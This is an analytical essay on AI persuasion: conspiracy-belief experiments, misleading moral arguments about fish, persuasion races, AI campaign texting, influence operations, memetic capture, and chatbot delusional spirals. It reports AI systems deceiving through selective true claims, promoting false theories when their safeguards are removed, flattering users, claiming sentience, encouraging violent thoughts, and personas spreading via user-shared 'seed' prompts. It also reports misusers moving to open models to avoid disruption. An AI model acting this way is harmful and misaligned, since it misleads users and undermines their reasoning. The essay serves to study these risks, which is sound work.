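The benefits of debate may also depend on whether the debaters know more than the judge. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. People in moral disagreements often have the same information. Ann and the debaters may know all the same facts about fish and still disagree about what follows from them.

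All these experiments used questions with known answers. Researchers couldn't run them on the question of how much animals matter morally, because they couldn't mark the answers right or wrong. They can measure how far a chatbot shifts people's moral judgments, as Lyu and colleagues did, but they can't measure in the same way how far it improves them. An attacker can therefore measure success on moral questions where a defender has no comparable measure.

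### Into conspiracy theories and out of them

Experiments on conspiracy theories more directly compare persuading people of something false with persuading them of something true. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

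| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Plainly false claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy rule, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. This doesn't support the strong claim that people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, but it is still worrying, because the truth gave people no general protection against being misled. Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

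The accuracy rule cut the AI's power to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds and left its power to argue against them roughly intact. The drop was partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it once it began listing true facts. In the remaining conversations, the AI with the accuracy rule still had 64% of the standard version's effect.

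Accurate claims can therefore still mislead. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In each of these three experiments, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Ben's AI did much the same when it told Ann only six of the ten considerations about animals, and it would have passed any test that checked the accuracy of its claims one at a time.

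Participants also recovered quickly when corrected. After the first experiment, an AI system told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is strong evidence against the idea that a false argument does permanent damage before anyone can answer it. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript and information that the earlier system had lied. Ann would have to notice that she needed a correction, and Ben's AI has no incentive to disclose any deception.

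In the fourth experiment, participants drafted social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while hearing the case for one had little effect on what they would share. Nobody posted anything, but people may be more careful about claims they have to defend in front of others than about what they believe privately.

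How far an AI will mislead also depends on its developer. Three of the four newer models in that experiment promoted conspiracy theories effectively when instructed to, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against them. Such a safeguard is harder to build for moral arguments. A developer can train a model to refuse to claim that the moon landing was fake, but training it to refuse to claim that fish don't matter would mean taking a side in a live moral dispute.

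### An argument about fish

A short moral argument can be misleading without containing a single false statement of fact. Suppose Ben's AI sends Ann this one:

1. Harming a creature is wrong in itself only if the creature has an interest in avoiding the harm.
2. A creature has an interest in avoiding something only if it can think about that thing and want to avoid it.
3. A fish cannot think about an injury that hasn't happened yet.
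4. So injuring a fish is not wrong in itself.

Ann might wonder about the third step, which is at least partly a question for biologists. But the argument fails even if that step is true, because "interest" changes its meaning. The first step is plausible when "interest" means what is good for a creature, and the second when it means what the creature cares about.

Ann can test the argument by keeping one meaning of "interest" throughout. If "interest" means what is good for a creature, the second step is false, because avoiding lead poisoning is good for a baby who can't think about it. If it means what a creature cares about, the second step is fine, but the first then implies that poisoning a baby with lead isn't wrong in itself. Neither reading gives her a new reason to accept the conclusion.

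The argument takes four sentences to write, while finding and explaining its flaw took two paragraphs. But once Ann has thought of the example of the baby, she can use it to answer any version of the argument that relies on the same confusion, even if Ben's AI replaces "interest" with "stake" or "concern". She can also share the example with everyone else who has received the argument.

Longer arguments give the attacker more ambiguity to exploit. If an argument contains ten words with two meanings each, there are 1,024 ways to read it, even if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. Someone defending the argument can answer each objection by saying that the critic chose the wrong reading. Ann can shift the work of sorting through these readings back to Ben's AI by asking it to define its terms before the discussion starts and stick to those definitions, so that she has only one reading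 to examine. If the AI won't do it, she has learned something about the argument with almost no effort.

People with very different values can agree that a word in a moral argument changed its meaning, that the conclusion doesn't follow, or that a factual premise is false. But if the argument passes these tests, they have no agreed way to test its moral premises.

### When the conclusion is repugnant

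Ben's AI might drop the equivocation and accept what the argument implies about babies. It could say that poisoning a baby is wrong only because of the adult the baby will become and the people who love it. Ann would then have no logical flaw to find, but she may still recoil from the idea that a baby's pain doesn't matter for its own sake. She would have to decide how much that reaction should count against the argument.

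She could reasonably treat it as evidence against the premises. Someone who is 90% confident in each of five independent premises should be only 59% confident that all of them are true. A valid argument shows that she can't accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't show which of them to give up. If she was more confident that a baby's pain matters than that every premise was true, she should conclude that at least one premise is false. She can therefore resist an obfuscated argument without finding the faulty step.

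But people have also recoiled from correct conclusions. Many once found interracial marriage repugnant, and they could have used the same reasoning to dismiss every argument for allowing it just as confidently.

How much evidence Ann's reaction provides depends on how often people recoil from false moral conclusions compared with true ones. Suppose they recoil from 80% of false conclusions and 40% of true ones. If Ann initially thought the conclusion equally likely to be true or false, she should think it about 67% likely to be false after recoiling from it. But if people recoil from true and false conclusions equally often on questions about who counts morally, her reaction is not evidence either way. These rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require already knowing which conclusions are true.

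She can look for indirect signs that a reaction is suspect, such as whether it protects her own comfort, comes from disgust at something unfamiliar, or disappears when she learns more about those affected. Her concern for a baby in pain passes these tests fairly well, while a diner's annoyance at being told that fish matter does worse. But these are rules of thumb, and a skilled persuader can apply them selectively. Ben's AI could dismiss Ann's sympathy for fish as sentimentality and later praise her dislike of vegetarian moralising as common sense.

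Philosophers haven't agreed on when to trust such reactions either. Totalism implies the repugnant conclusion, which is that an enormous population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Some philosophers think this refutes totalism, while others think people can't imagine such large numbers and should ignore how the conclusion feels. Experts have argued about this honestly for decades without settling it, so an AI trying to persuade Ann of either side would have plenty of respectable arguments to use.

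### When the attacker has the advantage

Ben's advantage is greatest when his AI is the only capable system Ann hears from and she has to decide soon. She is then like the people who heard from a single mistaken adviser, about half of whom gave up a correct answer. Ben's advantage is also large when an argument depends on many exact steps and nobody can find the bad one, or when it depends on a moral premise that Ann can judge only by intuition. In that last case, more computing power won't necessarily help her, because the defender's AI may be as unsure as she is whether the premise is true.

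Misleading arguments mostly lose their advantage when they rest on false factual claims that an equally capable opponent can examine, or on logical mistakes that someone can point to. Refuting such an argument may take longer than making it, but the refutation works when people hear it. It can work even if they hear it late, as long as they haven't yet acted on the argument.

Ann also doesn't need to refute an argument before declining to act on it. Refuting it might take years, but she can tell Ben's AI right away that she has found no mistake and still isn't committing her share of the future. This gives her time to look for the flaw and forces Ben to keep her persuaded for longer. How much harm this caution does depends on whether the argument is sound. If someone in the eighteenth century had heard a good argument against slavery and waited to act until every objection had an answer,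 the delay would have harmed enslaved people.

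## Why might rival parties race to build more persuasive AI?

So far, only Ben has tried to influence what Ann concludes. Suppose he has a rival, Clara, who wants people to give animals the same weight as humans. Ann and many others are undecided, and each of them controls a share of the future. Ben and Clara both have AI systems that serve them faithfully. Neither Ben nor Clara is malicious, and each would let people think in peace if they could trust the other to do the same. They may still end up competing to persuade people, even though both would prefer not to.

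### A game with two persuaders

Ben and Clara can each choose whether to use AI to change other people's values. The table shows how good each outcome is for them, with Ben's payoff first.

| | Clara refrains | Clara persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ben persuades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If neither party uses persuasive AI, people reflect undisturbed, and each side has a fair chance of winning on the merits. If both use it, their efforts roughly cancel out, but both have spent resources and face a public that thinks less clearly. If only one uses it, that side wins over most undecided people.

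Ben does better by persuading, whatever Clara does. If she refrains, he gets 4 by persuading and 3 by refraining. If she persuades, he gets 2 by persuading and 1 by refraining. The same is true for Clara, so both persuade and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Intent alignment doesn't help them. If Ben asks his AI what to do, a faithful AI will tell him to persuade, and one that served him better would persuade more effectively. The payoffs also leave out the harm to Ann's thinking if either side manipulates her.

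The same reasoning applies each time the technology improves. If their AI systems are equally persuasive, Ben can gain by getting a better one, and Clara then has to match it. Since the result depends mostly on who is ahead, they can both keep spending more without either gaining anything.

### What would change the payoffs

Ben gains exactly 1 by persuading, whatever Clara does, so he would refrain if persuading also lost him more than 1. That might happen if people turned against anyone they caught doing it. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded, though Ben only needs the effect to last until Ann acts.

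Suppose instead that a side faces a backlash only if it persuades alone, and that this lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Ben then does best by doing whatever Clara does. Both could happily refrain, but only if each trusted the other to refrain too. Penalties and inspections might create that trust if Ben and Clara could agree on them.

Repetition could also help. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that Clara refrains until Ben first persuades and then persuades forever. Ben can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) if he always refrains and 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) if he persuades from the start, so refraining is at least as good for him when *p* is ½ or more. But Clara has to notice that he has started persuading, and her threat won't deter him if one round can settle the matter for good, as it could if Ann is about to give her AI an instruction that she can't take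 back.

Ben might also expect to win. If his AI were much better than Clara's, a contest might give him 3.5 and her 1.5. He would then turn down a truce that offered him 3.

### Campaigns and governments that already persuade with AI

Some American election campaigns already face a choice like this. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes bots that text thousands of potential voters at once in the voice of a candidate. The bots also record what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), so voters hear only one side.

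Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal. Another firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. These are the sellers' own figures, and they don't show whether anyone's vote changed.

Republican campaigns have adopted the technology faster than Democratic ones. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican strategists to use AI, told Javaid that his side is "focused on winning with the tools that we have". The head of one traditional texting company thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all. Firms that sell the bots say their clients prefer not to disclose that they use them, partly to protect their methods. A campaign that refrained on principle would therefore struggle to learn whether its opponent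 had done the same.

The risk of annoying people doesn't seem to deter campaigns much. Before these bots, a professor told NPR's Scott Simon (2024) that election campaigns are "arms races" and that politicians face no penalty for texting too many people, apart from irritating some who weren't sympathetic anyway.

States use AI for persuasion as well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several other covert influence operations and says that such operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August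 2026, and lists state propaganda institutions among those responsible.

These reports are good evidence that states are trying to persuade people with AI, but weaker evidence that they succeed. The reports also include only the operations that the companies caught. In *Weaponising AI*, a commentary from the Department of War Studies at King's College London, Olejnik (2026) knows of no state agency or platform that systematically identifies large influence operations of this kind.

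Most of these campaigns and states use general-purpose models that others built, so for now they are racing to adopt persuasive AI more than to build it.

### Pressures that come from arguing about values

A losing candidate can usually run again, but someone who loses a contest over values may never get another chance. This makes people more afraid of falling behind.

Paul Christiano noticed that the possibility of manipulation gives people a reason to become smarter faster than they would like. Suppose Ben wants to change slowly, over many years, so that he can check each step, but Clara greatly improves her understanding of how people think. Ben can no longer talk to her safely unless he catches up, and the quickest way to do that may be to hand his thinking to an AI system he doesn't yet trust. Even if he did this purely in self-defence, he would lose the time that deferral was supposed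 to give him. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, he would also have given it his share of the future.

Christiano also expected some people to resist any attempt to protect deliberation from competition. Limits on advertising would hurt those with the most money to spend, and limits on shouting would hurt those whose views sound best when shouted. These people have reason to use their advantages while they still can, so the prospect of such limits could intensify competition before they take effect.

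The contest also favours people who are sure of their values. As Wei Dai pointed out, they can shut out opposing messages. They also have a definite conclusion to spread, whereas Ann can promote at most careful thinking while she is undecided. If Ben and Ann played the persuasion game against each other, their payoffs would not be symmetrical.

Dai considered whether AI systems might avoid such fights by merging into one system that serves all their principals. He expected the terms of a merger to reflect how much power each side had beforehand. People with complicated values and moral doubts would then enter the negotiations already weakened. Knowing this, Ann might be tempted to choose a side early so that she has a definite position to defend.

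This disadvantage may be smaller in practice than in theory. Undecided people could far outnumber zealots, and they share an interest in not being rushed. But they would have to recognise that interest and organise around it while Ben and Clara were both trying to recruit them.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Dai had imagined a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and get the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if such technology improved before AI became generally as capable as people. The tools he described include software that tests which message works on which group, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and AI coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next during a conversation. He also speculated about drugs that make people suggestible,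 and about inputs that could convert an AI system to another side. An attacker could search for such inputs by experimenting on a stolen copy.

Kokotajlo thought AI persuasion tools had a lot of room to improve. Some persuasion techniques work only after much trial and error, and no human has enough conversations to refine them, but an AI system could learn from millions. In an invented example, the system raises an awkward question about machine consciousness, lets the target get flustered, changes the subject, and returns a week later with an argument for machine rights. Half the targets go along with the argument, compared with a tenth otherwise.

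He also expected a lead to grow, because larger groups have more money and data to build persuasion tools, and the tools improve with use. If he is right, Ben has a strong reason to start before Clara does. Groups would also use the tools on their own members to keep them loyal, which could help some ideologies crowd out others.

Kokotajlo called all this speculation. He expected slow progress, better defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason, not mass insanity. But he thought even a modest decline would matter if it came just when people had to deal with advanced AI. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment as people usually understand it.

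One reader replied that what matters is how good people are at persuasion compared with the other skills that shape the future. Education also makes people better at arguing, and few would call it a threat. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, recent changes in education had not made people much more rational as a group, and he guessed that the internet had had a larger effect. His impression was that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade or so despite search engines and Wikipedia, but he offered no measurements.

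Later experiments support only part of his account. Chatbots did become strong persuaders, which he still doubted a year after writing the post. But Olejnik reports that generic approaches worked about as well as tailoring messages to individuals. This counts against the idea that the biggest gains will come from studying each target, although a short experiment gives an AI system little chance to learn about anyone. Persuasiveness seems to rise with the logarithm of a model's size. If so, each equal gain requires a model several times larger than the last, and a race based on size alone would soon become very expensive. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its messages with information, is a cheaper way to get ahead.

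### Could more rivals leave people better informed?

The game assumed that people think less clearly when both sides persuade, but Ann might be better off hearing from both. Olejnik expects that everyone involved in elections will soon have broadly equal access to these tools, and equally strong messages might cancel out.

Opposing messages could cancel out on average without cancelling out for any one person. Suppose each side's AI moves listeners 10 percentage points toward its side, and half the population talks only to Ben's while the other half talks only to Clara's. Average opinion stays the same, but a 20-point gap opens between the two halves. For the messages to cancel out in Ann's mind, she has to hear both.

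Economists have a more hopeful theory, in which each rival exposes what the other would prefer to hide. Suppose Ann wants to know whether a certain farmed fish feels pain. She will let Ben farm it if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it feels none, and she currently puts that chance at 30%. Ben can't lie about the results of a study, but he can choose its design. His study always reports "no pain" if the fish feels none, but also does so three sevenths of the time if the fish feels pain. It therefore has a 60% chance of reporting "no pain" (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). If it does, Ann should conclude that there is a 50% chance that the fish feels none (0.3/0.6). So there is a 60% chance that she lets Ben farm the fish, even though she knows how he designed the study and reasons perfectly.

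Clara can stop this by commissioning a study that settles the question whenever Ben's study reports "no pain". Ann then lets Ben farm the fish only if it really feels no pain, which happens 30% of the time. Ben can't undo this, because he can add to the information Clara reveals but can't take any away. The only stable outcome is that Ann learns the truth.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) proves a general version of this result. No outcome is stable if any persuader would prefer a more informative one. Adding persuaders, stopping them from colluding, or making their interests more opposed therefore never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. If some persuaders have strictly opposed interests, and those interests depend on the audience's beliefs in a sufficiently nonlinear way, the audience learns everything.

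Their proof relies on demanding assumptions. Persuaders start with no private information and can run any study at no cost, including one designed to build on a rival's. They choose their studies publicly and can prove the results. The audience shares the persuaders' initial beliefs, takes in everything and updates correctly. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that, without assumptions about which studies each persuader can run, competition can either increase or reduce what people learn. Competition is guaranteed to inform people at least as well as collusion only if each persuader can produce any more informative result alone, whatever the others reveal.

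The number of rivals can also affect how much they reveal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, a theoretical paper from 2020, models similar persuaders who compete for one person's choice by revealing how good their proposals are. They reveal more as their number grows, but full disclosure occurs only as that number approaches infinity.

Limited attention threatens the central step of the argument. If Ann doesn't have time to read everything, Ben can take information away just by burying Clara's one important study under fifty true but trivial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most.

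Limited attention can also remove the incentive to conceal information. Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) studied firms that compete for a consumer who finds it effortful to process information. Information about one firm can substitute for information about the other, so a firm gains nothing by withholding its own. In their model, this result requires both limited attention and a competitor. It might apply to a person choosing between two charities. It fits Ann's case less well if Ben can make her attend to him simply by sending more messages.

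Moral questions are a more serious problem for the theory. Clara can commission a study of whether fish feel pain, but no study can prove that their pain matters. The model also assumes that the audience's preferences are fixed, so persuaders can change only what the audience believes about the world, whereas Ben wants to change what Ann cares about. One could instead assume that Ann has a fixed desire to do what is right but is unsure what that is. She would still need moral evidence that both sides accepted as genuine.

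Much of moral argument also consists of working out what follows from things people already believe. Such arguments would tell perfectly rational people nothing new, because they would have worked this out already. Ann hasn't, and a bad argument can mislead her even when she knows all the relevant facts.

Rivals may also share an interest in leaving something out. If neither Ben nor Clara gains when Ann thinks about insects, competition gives them no reason to mention insects. The public might then hear an excellent debate about fish and never notice that it left out insects, which are far more numerous.

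### Experiments with two sides

Experiments offer some support for hearing both sides. In the studies by Rahman, Carro and their colleagues, debates between AI systems made human judges more accurate, but the judges were assessing factual questions with known answers.

In most persuasion experiments, people hear only one side at a time. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faced one persuader per conversation. The election studies that Olejnik discusses found that chatbots supporting Trump and chatbots supporting Harris could each change people's preferences in separate conversations. These results show that AI can argue effectively for either side, but not what happens when someone hears both.

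*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) comes closer. Some participants argued for their own political position against an AI that defended the opposite one. Compared with people who wrote an essay without an AI partner, they became less extreme on the issue (by 0.43 standard deviations) and less hostile towards people who disagreed with them (by 0.33). This is encouraging, because classroom debates between people had sometimes made participants more entrenched. But the comparison with the essay writers had limited statistical power, and becoming less extreme doesn't necessarily make someone's views more accurate, as it wouldn't have for someone who rightly opposed slavery.

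A second AI can also help the persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site talked with an AI that recommended an activity. The study included a second AI that could object to what the first had just said. People tended to conform when an AI was persuaded. Ben could exploit this by supplying both AIs. His second AI would raise Ann's doubts for her and then concede, leaving her with the impression that she had heard the other side. She would be much safer if Clara, or someone else with a real interest in proving Ben wrong, chose the second AI.

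### Who decides what the models will argue for

Suppose Ben and Clara use the same AI model, so neither has better technology. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the model's developer could still decide the contest by choosing which positions the model will argue for. Giving rivals equal access doesn't remove this power and may increase it, because everyone then depends on the same developer.

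The developer could disadvantage Ben without refusing to help him. Its model could argue brilliantly for Clara and give Ben accurate but dull prose, full of reminders that many people disagree. Ben might then conclude that his case was weak. This bias could also be unintentional. A company that trains its model to avoid endorsing cruelty could easily make it a poor advocate for anyone who thinks animals don't matter. A rule requiring equal effort for every position would avoid that bias, but it would also require the company to provide first-rate arguments for views it considers monstrous.

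Those who build and deploy the models may also have the most influence over whether persuasion is honest, since participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. A developer could use this influence well, for instance by making its model equally truthful for Ben and Clara. Cheap, truthful persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

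Ben can escape a particular supplier by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Olejnik thinks professional influence operations may prefer such models, because a company that hosts a model can more easily detect and disrupt its misuse. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic says it has seen banned or frustrated users make this switch. Mali's government, for example, ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models, and a propagandist could do the same.

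Switching to an open model would make Ben less persuasive if the best closed models were larger or better trained, and a small disadvantage could matter in a close contest. Developers of open models also make training choices that affect which views the models defend well, so unless Ben can retrain the model himself, he may only be exchanging one company's choices for another's.

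## How could self-spreading ideas take over a whole society?

Ben and Clara each know what they want other people to conclude, but an idea can also prevail without anyone planning it, if the people who hold it usually teach it to others and seldom give it up. Memetic capture happens when ideas take over a person's or community's outlook because they spread and persist well, not because they are true or good. The term comes from "meme", which originally meant any idea or habit that people copy from one another.

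In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) explains how AI could make such a takeover more likely, drawing heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher. Religions and political ideologies already compete for followers, and the most successful ones succeed partly because they urge followers to convert others and stay loyal. Such creeds haven't taken over completely, because other things also affect which ideas survive. False ideas tend to lose followers when they clash with experience. For example, a creed that forbids medicine will lose more children to disease. Luck matters too, since a promising movement can collapse when its founder dies early. People also pass ideas on imperfectly. Children adopt only some of their parents' beliefs, and converts soften or misremember the message.

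Persuasive AI could weaken all of these limits. Followers who talked every day to an AI that shared their creed would be less likely to abandon the creed, and the AI could teach every child the same doctrine in the same words. If it could also explain away awkward facts, whether the creed was true would matter less to its survival. Barnes therefore expects better persuasion technology to favour ideologies that spread aggressively, and to do so more reliably than the present world does.

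Accurate copying matters because a creed's success may depend on one particular rule. Suppose a creed grows because one of its rules requires parents to raise their children in it, and 90% of those who inherit the creed also inherit that rule. After ten generations, only about 35% of family lines would still have the rule. If AI tutors raised the inheritance rate from 90% to 99%, about 90% of family lines would still have it.

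### How fast a creed could grow

Suppose 1% of people hold a creed, so the odds that a random person holds it are 1 to 99. If each generation multiplies those odds by *g*, they will be *g*ⁿ/99 after *n* generations. Half the population will hold the creed when *g*ⁿ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln *g* generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 25.2 generations (630 years) if *g* is 1.2, and about 6.6 generations (165 years) if *g* is 2.

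The odds won't keep growing at a steady rate if many followers leave. Suppose couples who hold the creed average three children, other couples average two, and no outsider converts. Children who leave the creed join the rest of the population and have smaller families.

| Children who keep the creed | Followers multiply each generation by | Generations from 1% to half the population | Share at which the creed levels off |
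|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | Never gets there | 40% |
| 90% | 1.35 | About 17 | 70% |
| 100% | 1.5 | About 11 | 100% |

When a fifth of the children raised in the creed leave it, they add to the rest of the population until it grows as fast as the creed does, and the creed's share stops rising. If AI stopped them from leaving, that share could keep rising until the creed took over, even without persuading any outsiders.

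These numbers are invented, and both models leave out a lot. They include only one creed, but a rival with the same advantage would grow just as fast, so neither would gain on the other, although people might find it harder to leave either. The models also assume that the advantage never changes, whereas large movements tend to split and provoke opposition. A human generation may also be the wrong unit of time. Adults can convert one another in weeks, so a creed that spread through conversations could double its odds seven times in far less than 165 years.

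It also matters whether people act on a belief. Barnes distinguishes beliefs that strongly affect how people act from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind are probably easier to change but less consequential, so half a population might profess a belief without basing any important decision on it. She adds that the more people profess a belief, the more likely it is that some of them will take it seriously.

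A more general objection to Kokotajlo's work on persuasion tools is that the values that spread best after a change in technology will probably resemble those that spread best before it, so people shouldn't end up with very strange values. For example, someone who tried to get everyone to devote their lives to making paperclips would lose to almost any rival. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips, but he thought technology might change faster than ideas can adapt to it. He also saw no reason to assume that the values that spread best are good ones, even when technology stays the same.

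### How persuasive the AI would have to be

Barnes had doubts about whether AI could become persuasive enough soon enough. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly in prehistory, so evolution has probably left few easy ways for a stranger to manipulate someone. She also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, which suggests that brief political messages have little effect. But she thought the main limit on persuasion was the time one person can spend with another. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and an AI system could spend as much time with everyone as a friend or spouse does.

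She therefore described three levels of persuasive AI. For each, she guessed how likely it was that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, it would become possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning.

| Type of AI | What it would achieve with about half of people | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, though they knew it might lie | 15% |
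| Companion | After some months, it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They ask its advice on questions they can't check, and let it filter much of what they read | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers", but her description of the persuader shows why the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may not offer much protection. The AI only has to make people trust it enough to come back before the effect of one conversation wears off.

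Many people now spend that kind of time with AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 52% of American teenagers said they did so regularly. The surveys don't show whether these companions changed anyone's opinions.

### Communities that shut out the world

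Persuasive AI could also lead communities to isolate themselves. Parents who fear that somebody else's AI will manipulate their children have a reason to show them only material that fits the family's beliefs. Barnes thinks that in an extreme case, society could split into isolated ideological "clades", a word biologists use for branches of the tree of life. People in different clades would have trouble cooperating and could no longer reflect on moral questions together.

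AI safety researchers have debated a scenario in which Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. It assumes that AI systems do what their users want, power remains widely spread, and everyone has enough to live on. The main change is that isolation has become easier. Today, parents who want to keep out other ideas have to check every book and film, and many of their children meet those ideas anyway when they leave home. A community's own AI could write thousands of absorbing novels that reflect its values, teach calculus superbly without mentioning evolution, and check every message for signs of doubt. Children wouldn't need to join the outside world to earn a living. If medicine also ended ageing, no younger generation would replace the elders who made the rules.

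The parents in the scenario are partly right to be afraid, because the outside world would meanwhile become more dangerous. Few skilled manipulators today would spend years studying an ordinary person, because the reward wouldn't be worth their time. With cheap AI, someone could study and manipulate everybody that closely.

Such communities may stay closed, because many people care more about a belief at the centre of their lives than about any general principle of good reasoning. If an AI told them that their faith was unfounded, they might switch to another AI. Optimists expect these communities to open up eventually, because people who think carefully will want their beliefs to fit the evidence. Wei Dai hopes that philosophers could one day give an account of good reasoning that nearly everyone accepts, much as people now accept mathematical proof. But people may judge any such account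 by whether it undermines their own beliefs.

A more practical objection is that nobody could stay sealed off forever. Most people would eventually come across an honest chatbot that cared about their welfare and patiently won them over. But the community couldn't easily distinguish this chatbot from a manipulative one that claimed to be honest, so its members would have the same reason to let their own AI screen both.

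There are serious reasons to let communities isolate themselves. The United States already allows parents to teach their children at home, and many people would think it illiberal for a government to decide which ideas everyone must hear. Whoever controlled such a policy could also use it to take over a whole society at once, which is a worse danger than a few closed communities. Isolation also preserves disagreement, because if nearly everyone else made the same moral mistake after consulting the same few AI systems, a community that had never listened to those systems might be the only one left to object. Finally, people who want to think carefully may need to limit outside pressure for a while, and a ban on isolation could harm them.

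The case is weaker for children, who haven't chosen to be isolated. It also assumes that a closed community affects only its own members. In the model above, a creed whose members have larger families than their neighbours and keep all their children in it eventually takes over, even if those members only want to be left alone. Long before then, they might form a permanent voting bloc or control a large share of future resources. A society could let adults isolate themselves and guarantee children some contact with outsiders, but the parents would see that contact as the danger they were trying to avoid.

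### Delusions, and personas that users pass on

Nobody has observed anything close to a society-wide takeover. The nearest examples are chatbots that reinforced individual users' delusions, and a group of strange AI characters that users spread online.

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the 391,562 messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

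These figures describe severe cases and don't measure how common such cases are. Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The logs also can't show what these people would have believed if they had never used a chatbot. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that isn't enough to estimate a rate either.

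The problem persists in newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such delusional spirals. The models showed behaviour characteristic of the spirals. Because the test uses conversations that have already gone wrong, it doesn't show how often the models would lead a new user into a spiral.

A delusion has to pass from one person to others to count as a self-spreading idea. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found chatbot personas that spread with their users' help. Typically, a chatbot takes on a persona, a character with its own name and manner, that claims to have awakened and talks about spirals, recursion and consciousness. The user begins to post the persona's manifestos and may start a forum for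 it. Many users also share "seeds", prompts written to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also make "spores", collections of text that can revive a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model.

These personas hold people's attention and get them to make copies, as we would expect of a successful creed if Barnes is right. But Lopez found the cases by searching for them and gives no count. Much of the similarity between them may also have a common source. Most cases began with one model, GPT-4o, and many users seem to have reached the same themes independently, since some were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. If GPT-4o told thousands of people much the same thing, the ideas spread from the model to each user more than from one user to another. The phenomenon declined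 noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI retiring GPT-4o, although users successfully campaigned for its return within days.

Readers also disputed the comparison with parasites. One argued that it leaves out what users believe, since anyone who thought a persona was a sentient being in distress would naturally want to help it. The reader likened this to describing Christianity as a text that gets people to copy it, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't make the persona harmless. Another reader thought the spread could be studied without settling whether the personas are sentient, because the versions that claim to be sentient will spread better either way.

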